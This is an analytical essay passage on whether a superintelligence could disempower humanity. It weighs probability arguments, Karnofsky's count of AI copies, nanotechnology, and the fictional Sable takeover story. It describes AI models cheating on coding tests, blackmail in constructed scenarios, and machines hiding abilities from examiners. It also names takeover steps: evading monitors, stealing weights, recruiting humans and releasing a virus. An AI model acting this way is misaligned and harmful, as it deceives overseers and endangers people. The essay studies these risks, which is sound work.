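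Yudkowsky and Soares list AI models that cheated on coding tasks and, in constructed scenarios, resorted to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. That is a fair reply to the claim that AI systems have alien motives, but even human-like cheating makes a test less reliable. How much less depends on how well the system can recognise a test and keep up a pretence. People can therefore lower their trust in testing gradually as systems improve, without having to either trust every test or shut down every laboratory.

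### From what a machine wants to what it can do

Danaher's argument is about a machine's intentions. He doesn't challenge Bostrom's premise that a superintelligence could overpower humanity, and says he grants many such claims to concentrate on the tests. So his paper alone can't show whether it is absurd or right to expect a superintelligence to win by unknown means.

Part of it carries over, because a machine that plays dumb is hiding its abilities. A poor result in a hacking test would then be weak evidence of how well the machine could hack. The sceptical theists' own argument is an even closer match. Rowe reasons from "we can find no good that would justify this" to "there is none". Reasoning from "we can find no way for a machine to defeat us" to "there is none" is the same kind of inference.

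The comparison with sceptical theism breaks down because God is supposed to be omnipotent and a superintelligence is not. Wilks (2009), in *Skeptical Theism and Empirical Unfalsifiability*, argues that sceptical theists have "an inexhaustible method of defense", because they can protect any claim about God from any evidence by saying that God may have an unknown strategy. They could do so even in a world where every creature lived in the worst pain it could bear without passing out. If a critic objected that a loving God would probably not choose such a strategy, they could appeal to an unknown higher strategy for choosing strategies.

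A superintelligence would be bound by physics, which rules out some plans no matter who makes them. Precautions can also stop plans that nobody has foreseen if all the plans need the same thing. For example, a machine that runs in a single building stops when the building loses power, whatever its plan. Cutting off a shared requirement is therefore a better strategy for a sceptic than blocking plans one at a time, but it works only while the machine is confined to places that people can switch off.

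Ignorance is also a poor reason to be confident that humans would lose. Danaher mentions the philosopher Robert Lovering's objection that sceptical theism undermines every argument *for* God, since all of them rely on some claim about what God would do. Similarly, if people can't judge what a superintelligence could do, they can't judge that it would win. There might be obstacles to its victory that nobody has imagined, as well as routes. Spectators can be sure that a chess engine will win only because they know its record. An appeal to unimaginable methods can answer the complaint that nobody has described a route, but it can't show that one exists.

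### When "I see none" means "there is none"

In 1984 Wykstra proposed a principle that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy simplifies as follows: a person who has looked for something and not found it may conclude that it isn't there only if they have good reason to think they would probably have noticed it. Someone who looks down at a garden from the twentieth floor and sees no caterpillars shouldn't conclude that there are none, and neither should a doctor who drops a needle, looks at it closely and sees no viruses on it. Similarly, a beginner who watches Kasparov play Deep Blue and sees no way for the computer to get out of check shouldn't conclude that there isn't one.

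Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, restate the principle in terms of probability, which makes it possible to say how much a failed search is worth. Suppose a group of security experts begin by thinking it 50% likely that some route to defeat exists. They search and find none. Let m be the chance that they would miss a route that was really there. If there is no route they are certain to find none, so the probability that one exists is now

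0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5) = m / (1 + m)

If the experts would miss a real route only 10% of the time, their failure to find one lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to about 9%. If they would miss it 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%. Wykstra and Perrine count evidence as strong when it can move someone from undecided to about 99% belief. The experts' failure to find a route would meet that standard only if they would miss a real one no more than about 1% of the time.

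Some critics think the principle rules out too much. Suppose a child at a day-care centre has slept at nap time every day for three months, and the parents infer that the child is asleep today. The critics say the principle would reject this reasonable inference, because the past record would be the same if today were an exception. Wykstra and Perrine think their probabilistic version avoids this problem, but philosophers still disagree. The objection makes little difference to searches for a hidden route, because what matters there is how often the searchers would miss one.

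That number varies enormously. In noughts and crosses, a patient person can check every possible game, so finding no winning strategy against a careful opponent proves that there is none. The Go program KataGo is at the other extreme. For years its users saw no way for a weak player to beat it, though the ring trick would have worked all along and a beginner can understand it. They had looked for weaknesses by playing normal games, which were very unlikely to reveal this one.

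People trying to list the ways a superintelligence could defeat humanity are in a worse position than KataGo's users were, because they can't run the contest and can only consider routes that humans can think of. By Wykstra's principle, their failure to find a good route is weak evidence that none exists. It should change their estimate only slightly, so their conclusion depends mostly on the probability they started with.

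### Ten known routes and one blank line

A government might list ten ways a hostile superintelligence could take control, such as releasing an engineered virus or seizing the power grid. If years of work on defences leave each route with a 1% chance of success, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

The list needs one more line, for routes that nobody has thought of. Forecasters call the probability on that line a catch-all. If it is 50%, the machine fails only when the ten known routes and the unknown ones all fail:

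1 − (0.99^10 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.452 = 0.548

The total is now about 55%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Catch-all | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 54.8% |
| 90% | 91.0% |

Suppose the government halves the danger from every known route. The total falls from 9.6% to 4.9% with no catch-all, but only from 54.8% to 52.4% with a catch-all of 50%. Two people can therefore agree about viruses, power grids and everything else on the list, and still disagree widely about the total danger because they assign different probabilities to the catch-all.

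The assumption of independence has little effect on the total. The ten known routes would have a combined chance of 1% if the same circumstances made them all succeed or fail together, and 10% if no two could ever work on the same occasion. The 50% catch-all is much larger than either figure. A more serious problem is that the table leaves out unknown defences. If there were an even chance that something unforeseen would stop the machine whatever it tried, the total would fall from 55% to about 27%. Proponents can reply that the more intelligent side should be better at exploiting the unforeseen. That is plausible, but it is a reason to give unknown defences a lower probability, not to leave them out.

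Choosing 50% to express ignorance is arbitrary, because the figure comes from how one divides up the possibilities and not from any evidence about the world. Someone who knows nothing and asks whether there is an unknown route might say 50%. If the same person asks whether there are no such routes, one or several, and treats the three answers as equally likely, the chance of at least one is 67%.

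Comparing independent lists could give some evidence of how many routes to human disempowerment people have missed. Suppose two teams work separately, each lists 20 routes, and ten routes appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, which suggests that it finds about half of all routes. There would then be about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 30, so about ten are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Two teams of humans would probably overlook some of the same routes, which would make the estimate too low, so it should be read as a minimum. It also does not show whether the missing routes would work.

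### How often are experts wrong about what is impossible?

Further evidence comes from the record of experts who were confident that something couldn't happen. Two more cases, both from computer science, occurred in October 2026.

One concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have about 1,000 settings and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems, from chip design to timetables, can take this form.

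People had found shortcuts that avoid trying every setting, but the work still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, adding some fixed number of switches at least doubles the work in the worst case, whatever method anyone uses. Computer scientists later based many other results on this hypothesis.

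The exponential time hypothesis is false, as the title of Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) says. On 26 October, OpenAI released a method found by one of its models. With this method, the number of extra switches needed to double the work keeps growing as the puzzle gets larger. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dated the next day, gives another method, which also counts how many settings work. As 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves helped check OpenAI's proof. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team rewrote it before publication.

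The other case was multiplying two n-digit numbers, which takes about n² steps with the schoolbook method. By 2019, mathematicians had reduced this to about n log n, or roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion for million-digit numbers. David Harvey, who had helped achieve this, wrote in an October 2026 note that experts widely believed n log n was the best possible. But OpenAI had published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer steps, one of the results Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*.

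Both beliefs rested largely on the fact that able people had looked for a better method for decades and found none. By Wykstra's principle, this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because there are infinitely many possible methods and human researchers may have been likely to miss the ones that worked.

But neither discovery gave anyone much new power. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's method does anything cleverer than try every setting. For the better of the method's two versions, the puzzle must have at least 2^131071 switches or rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the method offers no shortcut in practice. The improvement on n log n is also far too small to threaten anyone.

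Experts may not have been that sure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, either. The abstract of a tutorial on it, the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, mentions many consequences of its being true and many of its being false, which is how people treat a useful assumption. Computer scientists have been much more confident that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) agrees with Aaronson's remark that other sciences would already have declared this a law of nature. Nobody had proved or refuted P ≠ NP by the beginning of December 2026.

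Other limits have held, and some have turned out to be stricter than experts thought. An AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which restricts what quantum computers can do. Many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, but it turned out to be 9/4, so the best possible method is slower than they had hoped. The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. The speed-of-light limit has held through more than a century of tests.

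Some limits on what a superintelligence could do are better supported than others. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, and a superintelligence couldn't get round that any more than it could find a largest whole number. Energy conservation has passed many kinds of direct tests. A limit is much more likely to fail if people believe in it only because nobody has found a way past it. Most claims that a machine couldn't defeat humanity are of this kind, since they rely on nobody having come up with a convincing plan for how it could.

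Sometimes such a limit fails with enormous practical effects. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". Another physicist, Leo Szilard, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first atomic bombs exploded 12 years later.

Overturned beliefs make the news and most confirmed ones don't, so a list of famous examples exaggerates how often experts are wrong, and we shouldn't use these cases to estimate an error rate. A fair estimate would start from predictions that experts wrote down, with probabilities, before anyone knew the answers.

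Even a fair count would measure only one part of the catch-all. A machine can win by an unknown route only if the route exists, the machine finds it, and the machine can carry it out with the resources it has before anyone stops it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is evidence about the first requirement and, because a machine found the method, about the second, but not about the third. If each requirement had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the catch-all would be 12.5%, and the total in the government's example would be about 21%. These 50% figures are as arbitrary as the original one, and anyone can make a danger look small by dividing it into enough uncertain steps. Still, the record makes a catch-all close to zero hard to defend, though it does not come close to justifying 90%.

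### What should change the number

A proponent can answer the charge of unfalsifiability by saying in advance which observations would lower the probability they assign to the catch-all, and then lowering it if those observations occur. The charge is fair against someone who would keep that probability at 90% whatever happened.

The most useful evidence would come from exercises in which defenders seal a list of every route of attack they can think of, and capable AI systems then attack a well-defended test network or play the hostile side in a war game. Suppose that in 30 exercises every successful attack uses a route on the list. If unlisted routes turned up in 10% of such exercises, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the true rate is probably below 10%. The probability assigned to unlisted routes should fall further if stronger attackers win more often but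 still only by listed routes. It should also fall if people show that every route depends on something they can withhold, and skilled attackers then fail to get around the restriction.

Attacks from outside the list should make the argument more credible, especially if the defenders can't explain them afterwards. So should a method for 3-SAT that beats existing ones on problems of the size that chip designers face, since a limit would then have failed in practice as well as in theory. A single attack that got past a supposedly universal restriction would be stronger evidence than several new variations on known attacks.

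The reassuring results need more caution than the alarming ones. A system can win an exercise only by finding a route that works, but it can fail even when such a route exists. Thirty exercises against today's systems show little about a far more capable attacker, which might see routes that today's systems miss. And if Bostrom is right that a machine might play dumb, it could find an unlisted route and choose not to use it in front of its examiners.

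## Does the danger depend on unimaginable abilities?

Some people who worry about AI avoid claims about routes that nobody has thought of, because nobody can check them. They use a lower-bound argument, which shows that an agent could do at least a certain amount with means that people already understand. For example, a householder who can open the back window with a ruler can conclude that a professional burglar could get in too, without knowing any burglar's tricks.

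The inference from the weaker agent to the stronger one works only if the stronger agent has everything the weaker one used. For instance, if a more capable AI needs ten times as much computing power, its owner can run only a tenth as many copies on the same hardware, so an argument that relies on the number of copies may not apply to it.

### What physics permits

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s, uses a related method called exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, a design made this way leads only to an understanding of what some future factory could make, whereas a design in ordinary engineering leads to a product.

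Drexler's example is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his point that people in the early 20th century understood the physics of rockets well but couldn't yet build large ones. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic formula:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket needs a total velocity change of about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. By the rocket equation, the starting mass must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times the final mass, so propellant has to make up about 88% of the rocket. That is difficult but possible, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes it easier. The equation can't be used to predict whether anyone will build such a rocket, or that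 the first satellite would not launch until 1957.

Drexler accepts this limit. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and not the consequences of human actions, so the method makes no forecast.

Exploratory engineering sets a minimum on what technology could one day do, but a lower-bound argument about AI concerns what one agent could do with the tools it can get. A superintelligence in 1903 with a perfect design for a Moon rocket would have had no factory to build it in. An argument that an agent would be dangerous because a technology is possible must also show that the agent could make the technology before people stopped it.

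### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a well-known lower-bound argument in 2022. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he lists the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom imagines, such as inventing overwhelming weapons, but his argument doesn't rely on them. He assumes that the AI can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He also assumes that many such systems will, "for some weird reason", work together to overthrow humanity, so that he can ask only whether they would succeed.

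They would have the advantage of numbers. Training an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, and when the training ends, the same computers can run copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second. Then

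10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That assumes the training took a year. If it took three months, the developer must have had four times as many computers, which could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

Three hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The copies might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or appear to do a company's work while using its machines for their own purposes.

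This argument does not assume that humans cannot foresee how a superintelligence would disempower them, because every step is something people already do. But the estimated number of copies depends on two inputs, and a tenfold error in either changes the estimate tenfold.

### What the 2026 figures say

Researchers can now check the arithmetic against real hardware. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's computers for running models could do about 10^25 operations a day and that its models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The equivalent number of workers depends on how one measures a worker. The second row below applies Karnofsky's assumption to the same hardware, and the other rows are Epoch AI's.

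| Measure of one worker | Workers that OpenAI's hardware could match |
|---|---|
| A brain, at 10^15 operations a second | About 100,000 |
| Karnofsky's copy, at 10^14 operations a second | About 1.2 million |
| The tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of human software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Human thinking speed, at 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day | About 80 million |

The first two rows count copies that run day and night, and the other two count eight-hour days. Epoch AI settled on about 7 million, but its plausible range runs from 400,000 to 300 million, so the exact figure means little.

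Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the whole industry's new hardware could run. A shortage of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye calculated the number of chips from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running simultaneously on the best models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so these agents could supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and supply the hours of 8 billion workers.

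So the world may have hardware for hundreds of millions of artificial workers about nine years earlier than Karnofsky supposed. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Karnofsky counted the computers that one developer used for training, while Li and Bye counted chips from every manufacturer. The agents in Li and Bye's estimate also can't yet do everything that a remote worker can. Karnofsky's argument depends on agents that can carry out long projects without human help, and running more copies of an agent doesn't give it that ability.

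MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the available hardware grows about 2.5-fold. At that rate, a million copies would become 625 million in two years. More recent figures support both parts of the estimate. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But companies may prefer to use these gains for more capable models instead of more copies.

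### Copies multiplied by speed

Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, expected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computers. The forecast calls these copies superintelligent, but suppose they think no better than people do. In one year they would do

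1,000,000 copies × 50 = 50 million years of human thinking

People work only about 40 hours of each 168-hour week, so 50 million copies working nonstop would do 50 million × 4.2, or about 210 million, work-years of labor each year. If the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand people worked for three years, they put in 300,000 work-years. The copies would match that in about half a day.

Fifty million copies at ordinary speed would do the same amount of thinking, but they would be less useful on a problem that doesn't split into parts. A line of reasoning that takes one person ten years would take a fast copy about ten weeks.

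Most people on the Manhattan Project, though, were building and running factories, and half a day of thinking could not have produced uranium without that work.

### What would hold the copies back

A hostile AI would first run short of chips. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of fast memory and advanced packaging, both of which AI chips need. A hostile AI would have trouble buying large numbers of chips without anyone noticing. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, whose government could in principle cut off most of the world's supply.

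Karnofsky admits that the AIs would have a harder time because people could switch off servers. He replies that servers rented by human allies would officially be human property, so the authorities might not find them. AIs with enough weapons and allies could also discourage attacks, as many small countries do today. Restricting AI to a few machines might not be safe either, because a single AI that broke into other servers could copy itself there and face little competition for space.

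Coordination among AIs is a harder problem for the argument, because Karnofsky assumes it. Critics say that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check. He answers that if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate, only the total numbers and resources on each side matter. That is true, but it leaves open whether the AIs would cooperate. If half of them stayed loyal to their owners, humans would have as many AIs on their side as against them.

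Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. Suppose each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Identical copies would probably not behave independently, so they might keep a secret better than a million people could. But they would also share weaknesses, so anyone who found a trick that worked on one could use it on all of them.

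People would fight back if they discovered the plan. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but thinks the AIs would behave like people planning a revolution, who mostly wait until they have a real chance. Once a conflict started, people might have to decide too quickly. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as saying that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have taken a much riskier course. An AI that thought 50 times faster than people could do nearly two years of thinking in those 13 days.

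Faster thinking also does little to speed up work that has to wait for experiments, such as drug trials. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* looks at chip research, robotics and biomedical research, and concludes that the pace of experiments is the most likely limit on progress. To do without human workers, an AI would need better robots and its own supply of chips. This objection therefore weakens the claim that AI could quickly become independent of people more than it weakens the claim that AI could harm them.

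### The dispute over nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, which would build things by putting molecules in exact positions, would remove much of that dependence if it worked. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would turn a simple fuel such as natural gas into large objects made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky has described microscopic diamond-like machines that could copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, and kill everyone. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

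Drexler (2013) argues in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that the technology rests on familiar principles. Very small devices can hold and precisely position reactive molecules, and computer models of stiff structures indicate that factory-style systems could do this at high speed.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, objected that holding a molecule in the right place isn't enough to control a reaction, because the surrounding atoms also have to guide it. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes him as saying that this takes "something very much like an enzyme". The enzymes in living cells mostly work in water and don't build diamond. Drexler replied that his machines wouldn't have to control every atom separately, because they would bring together molecules that were ready to react. Calculations support parts of his case, but nobody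 has built such a factory.

titotal, the blogger who played chess against Stockfish, is a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviews the research on building diamond structures molecule by molecule, with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who knows the experimental side. titotal doubts that an AI could invent the technology in a short time. Machine learning can speed up the simulations, but somebody still has to make the tools and find out whether the reactions work.

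Open Philanthropy reports that even Drexler is less certain of his analysis of small, mobile "assemblers" than of his analysis of manufacturing with atomic precision. Yudkowsky's machines, which must move about, find materials and copy themselves, are closer to the assemblers.

So this is a claim about what physics permits, and experts dispute it. It is not a lower bound based on what an agent could do with means that people already understand. Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't follow that an AI could build the machines before anyone noticed.

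Part of the argument does not depend on nanotechnology. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* points out that living things already copy themselves from simple materials, doubling in one to three days. A kilogram of anything that doubled every two days would become a million tonnes in 60 days if it had enough food and nothing stopped it, though in nature something always does. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double within days, but says the comparison alone is weak evidence about AI.

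*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* says that without nanotechnology, only the "tactical details" would change. Yet it also says that if a slightly superhuman AI needed mines, factories and ships, people might get two or three chances to make AI safe. That is a large change for anyone who expects only one chance. An AI that needed human industry for years would have to hide or bargain throughout, and people could use that time to find and stop it.

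### Easier to check, but perhaps too low

Critics can test a lower-bound argument one assumption at a time. Someone who thinks a human-level AI would need 10^15 operations a second, not 10^14, can divide Karnofsky's 300 million copies by ten and ask whether 30 million would still be enough. Critics can't do a similar calculation when an argument appeals to unimaginable methods.

An estimate of the danger based only on known abilities may be much too low. In 1930, a careful estimate of the worst weapon that hostile physicists could build with known means would have covered chemical explosives and poison gas but not the atomic bomb, which was 15 years away. Precautions against a few hundred million artificial office workers might likewise fail against a system that was far better at science than any of them.

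Showing that one example wouldn't work doesn't refute the general claim either. In a discussion of the nanotechnology essay, titotal wrote that it was an investigation of one proposed method and not a "conclusive debunking of AI risk as a whole". But anyone who expected humans to lose because of self-copying diamond machines should become less confident if those machines turn out to be impractical. If their confidence doesn't change, it must come from some other example or from the catch-all.

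## Why is the size of the gap hard to convey, and what has been tried?

Anyone who tries to explain how badly humans might do against a superintelligence has to decide how much detail to give. A description of one way it could win sounds like the plot of a film, and listeners can object to every step. But if they are told only that it would find some way, listeners suspect that the claim has no basis.

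Yudkowsky and Soares did both in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler, a former OpenAI employee who reviewed the book favourably, points out that they don't argue for any specific set of steps. They also spend three chapters on a detailed story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. They offer the story only as an example, but even reviewers who took the book seriously spent a good deal of space criticising it.

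### One story at 3%

Suppose a story has five steps. A machine copies itself out of a laboratory, stays hidden, earns money, pays people to build what it needs, and then disables its opponents. A sceptic gives each step a 50% chance, provided that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole story happens is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3%

The probability of about 3% applies only to this one story, though a sceptic might mistake it for the total danger. If there were 20 independent stories, each with a 3.1% chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be 1 − 0.969^20, or about 47%.

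Real stories would not be independent, because they share steps. Suppose all 20 begin with the machine escaping and staying hidden, and differ only in the last three steps. The shared steps have a 25% chance of succeeding, and each ending then has a 12.5% chance, so the total is

0.25 × (1 − 0.875^20) = 0.23, or about 23%

The total can't exceed 25%, however many endings a proponent adds. A sceptic who wants to lower it should therefore argue about escaping and hiding rather than whether a particular ending is silly.

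The 50% figures may also be too low for the later steps. A machine that had already escaped and hidden from its developers would probably be good at other things too. If each step after the first had an 80% chance, the single story would have about a 20% chance.

Detail can also mislead people by making a story more believable. In an experiment published in 1983 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. A detailed takeover story may therefore convince readers more than it should, unless they multiply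 the probabilities of its steps, in which case it may sound absurd.

### A species nobody has met

People can usually judge an unfamiliar danger by comparing it with something they have experienced, but nobody alive has dealt with a species more capable than humans. The closest experience is being outclassed by another person, such as a lawyer or a tennis player, so people tend to picture a superintelligence as a very clever human. A clever human has one body, needs sleep, and may boast or lose their temper, so someone who pictures a superintelligence this way will expect it to have weaknesses that people can exploit.

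Familiar stories may reinforce the picture of AI as humanlike. Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments of podcast guests and found four speakers who described a hostile uprising like those in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, in which a creation turns on its maker as a wronged or power-hungry person might.

Large ratios are also hard to grasp intuitively. Most people know that a billion is a thousand times a million, but many are still surprised that a million seconds is about 12 days and a billion seconds is about 32 years. Claims about AI often multiply two such ratios, such as a million copies each thinking 50 times faster than a person. Anyone can calculate that this amounts to 50 million years of thought in a single year, but it is hard to imagine what that would be like.

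The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* tries to avoid large gaps. It argues that a machine would need to be only slightly but consistently better than people at most things, and illustrates this with the team video game Dota 2. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has 2,000 to 2,500. The post assumes that every extra 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team will win. A player with 14,000 points in a game of 2,000-point players is eight such steps ahead, so the odds of that player's team winning are 3^8, or 6,561 to 1.

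The example is a good way to show how far the best players are above ordinary ones, but it makes a small advantage seem frightening by using the numbers for an enormous one. The gap in the example is eight steps, and a player who is only one step ahead has odds of 3 to 1 and still loses a quarter of the games.

### Staircases, slow motion and chess

The simplest device is a diagram of intelligence as a staircase, with an ant near the bottom, then a chicken, a chimpanzee and a human, and many empty steps above. It illustrates that intelligence need not stop at the human level. But whoever draws the diagram chooses the height of the steps, and nobody has a unit for measuring them. Yudkowsky's line from a mouse to Einstein has the same problem. The staircase also suggests that each new step would add as much power as the step from chimpanzee to human did, which is one of the claims in dispute.

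Slowed-down footage works better for conveying speed, because speed has units. In a film of a railway platform slowed 50 times, a passenger who takes ten seconds to reach the train needs more than eight minutes, and a four-second remark lasts over three minutes. This gives viewers some idea of how long a machine with that advantage could think between one human action and the next. It doesn't show what the machine could do with the time, since the film would look the same whether the machine was planning brilliantly or stuck. It also leaves out delays when the machine has to wait for a delivery or an experiment.

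Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares liken a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison conveys how one-sided a fight can be when one side has technology the other has never seen. But the soldiers of 1825 were presumably as intelligent as modern ones. The modern army also arrives with its weapons already made, whereas a new AI would have to acquire them while its opponents tried to stop it.

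Their book also has a parable, which Scott Alexander quotes at length in *Book Review*. It is set two million years ago, when gods who each sponsor a kind of living thing are competing for control of the Earth. The god of the early humans announces that it has nearly won. The scorpion-god objects that these creatures have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see where in their bodies humans would make rocket fuel. The parable shows how onlookers who know only the old ways of winning could miss a new one. But readers find the other gods foolish because they know how the game ended, and most species whose sponsors might have made the same boast are extinct.

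Playing against a handicapped chess engine gives people some direct experience of being outclassed, which no diagram conveys as well. Someone who begins a rook ahead may feel in control for twenty moves, then lose without knowing which move was the mistake. However, the lesson depends heavily on the engine and the handicap. After playing Stockfish without its queen, titotal became more confident that resources can beat intelligence. A much stronger player who faced Leela without a knight would probably have come away with the opposite view. In both cases, the players can see the whole board and neither side can change the rules.

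In 2002 Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI in private online conversations and persuaded people to let it out, though they had expected to keep it locked up. He never published the conversations.

### Sable and "AI 2027"

In the story, a company runs its new model, Sable, on all its chips at once to solve some hard mathematical problems. Sable develops a way of thinking that its monitors can't follow, and arranges for its goals to carry over into the weaker version the company sells to the public. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights, hack cryptocurrency accounts to pay for computers, and recruit people, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives people cancer a month later. To find treatments, humanity hands over huge amounts of computing power, which Sable eventually uses to become a superintelligence.

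The story shows that a machine could gain power by making people need its help, which the diagrams leave out. But it also makes the machine's success look like a run of lucky escapes. Alexander's *Book Review* calls it "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", because every twist gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing sounds crazy. He particularly objects to the new technique that makes Sable suddenly more capable, since the authors seem to have invented it to get the kind of AI they expect.

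Alexander prefers "AI 2027", a scenario he helped write, so he isn't a neutral judge. In that story, an AI gradually develops the wrong goals during testing inside a company. The company releases it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people hand over control of the economy bit by bit because it makes economic sense. No step is very surprising. But the story is easier to believe partly because the AI has less to overcome. Readers learn more about how carelessly people might give up control than about what a superintelligence could do to people who refused. The year in the title lets readers compare the scenario with events, but they may wrongly take a missed date as evidence that there is no danger.

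Kraus finds the behaviour of the humans in Sable's story unrealistic, and thinks it would be even less likely in a world with such capable AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start, yet its developers do no serious safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a terrible plague that lasts for years. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so the mathematical part of the story is no longer fiction, but that doesn't answer Kraus's objection to how people respond.

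Alexander has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from about 2005, who said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it run a factory. People now do such things willingly, so he sees no need for Sable to hack its way out. A rewrite that satisfied him would probably annoy the reader who thinks the story makes humans too careless, and vice versa.

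Adler hardly discusses the story. He writes that he isn't as certain as the authors but that certainty is the wrong standard, since even a 1% or 2% chance of everyone dying would be "absolutely outlandish" to tolerate if people could do anything about it. A reader can accept this without believing the story about Sable. The argument also depends less on the size of the gap, because someone who thinks humans would probably win could still find the risk too high.

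### What happens when people hear the arguments

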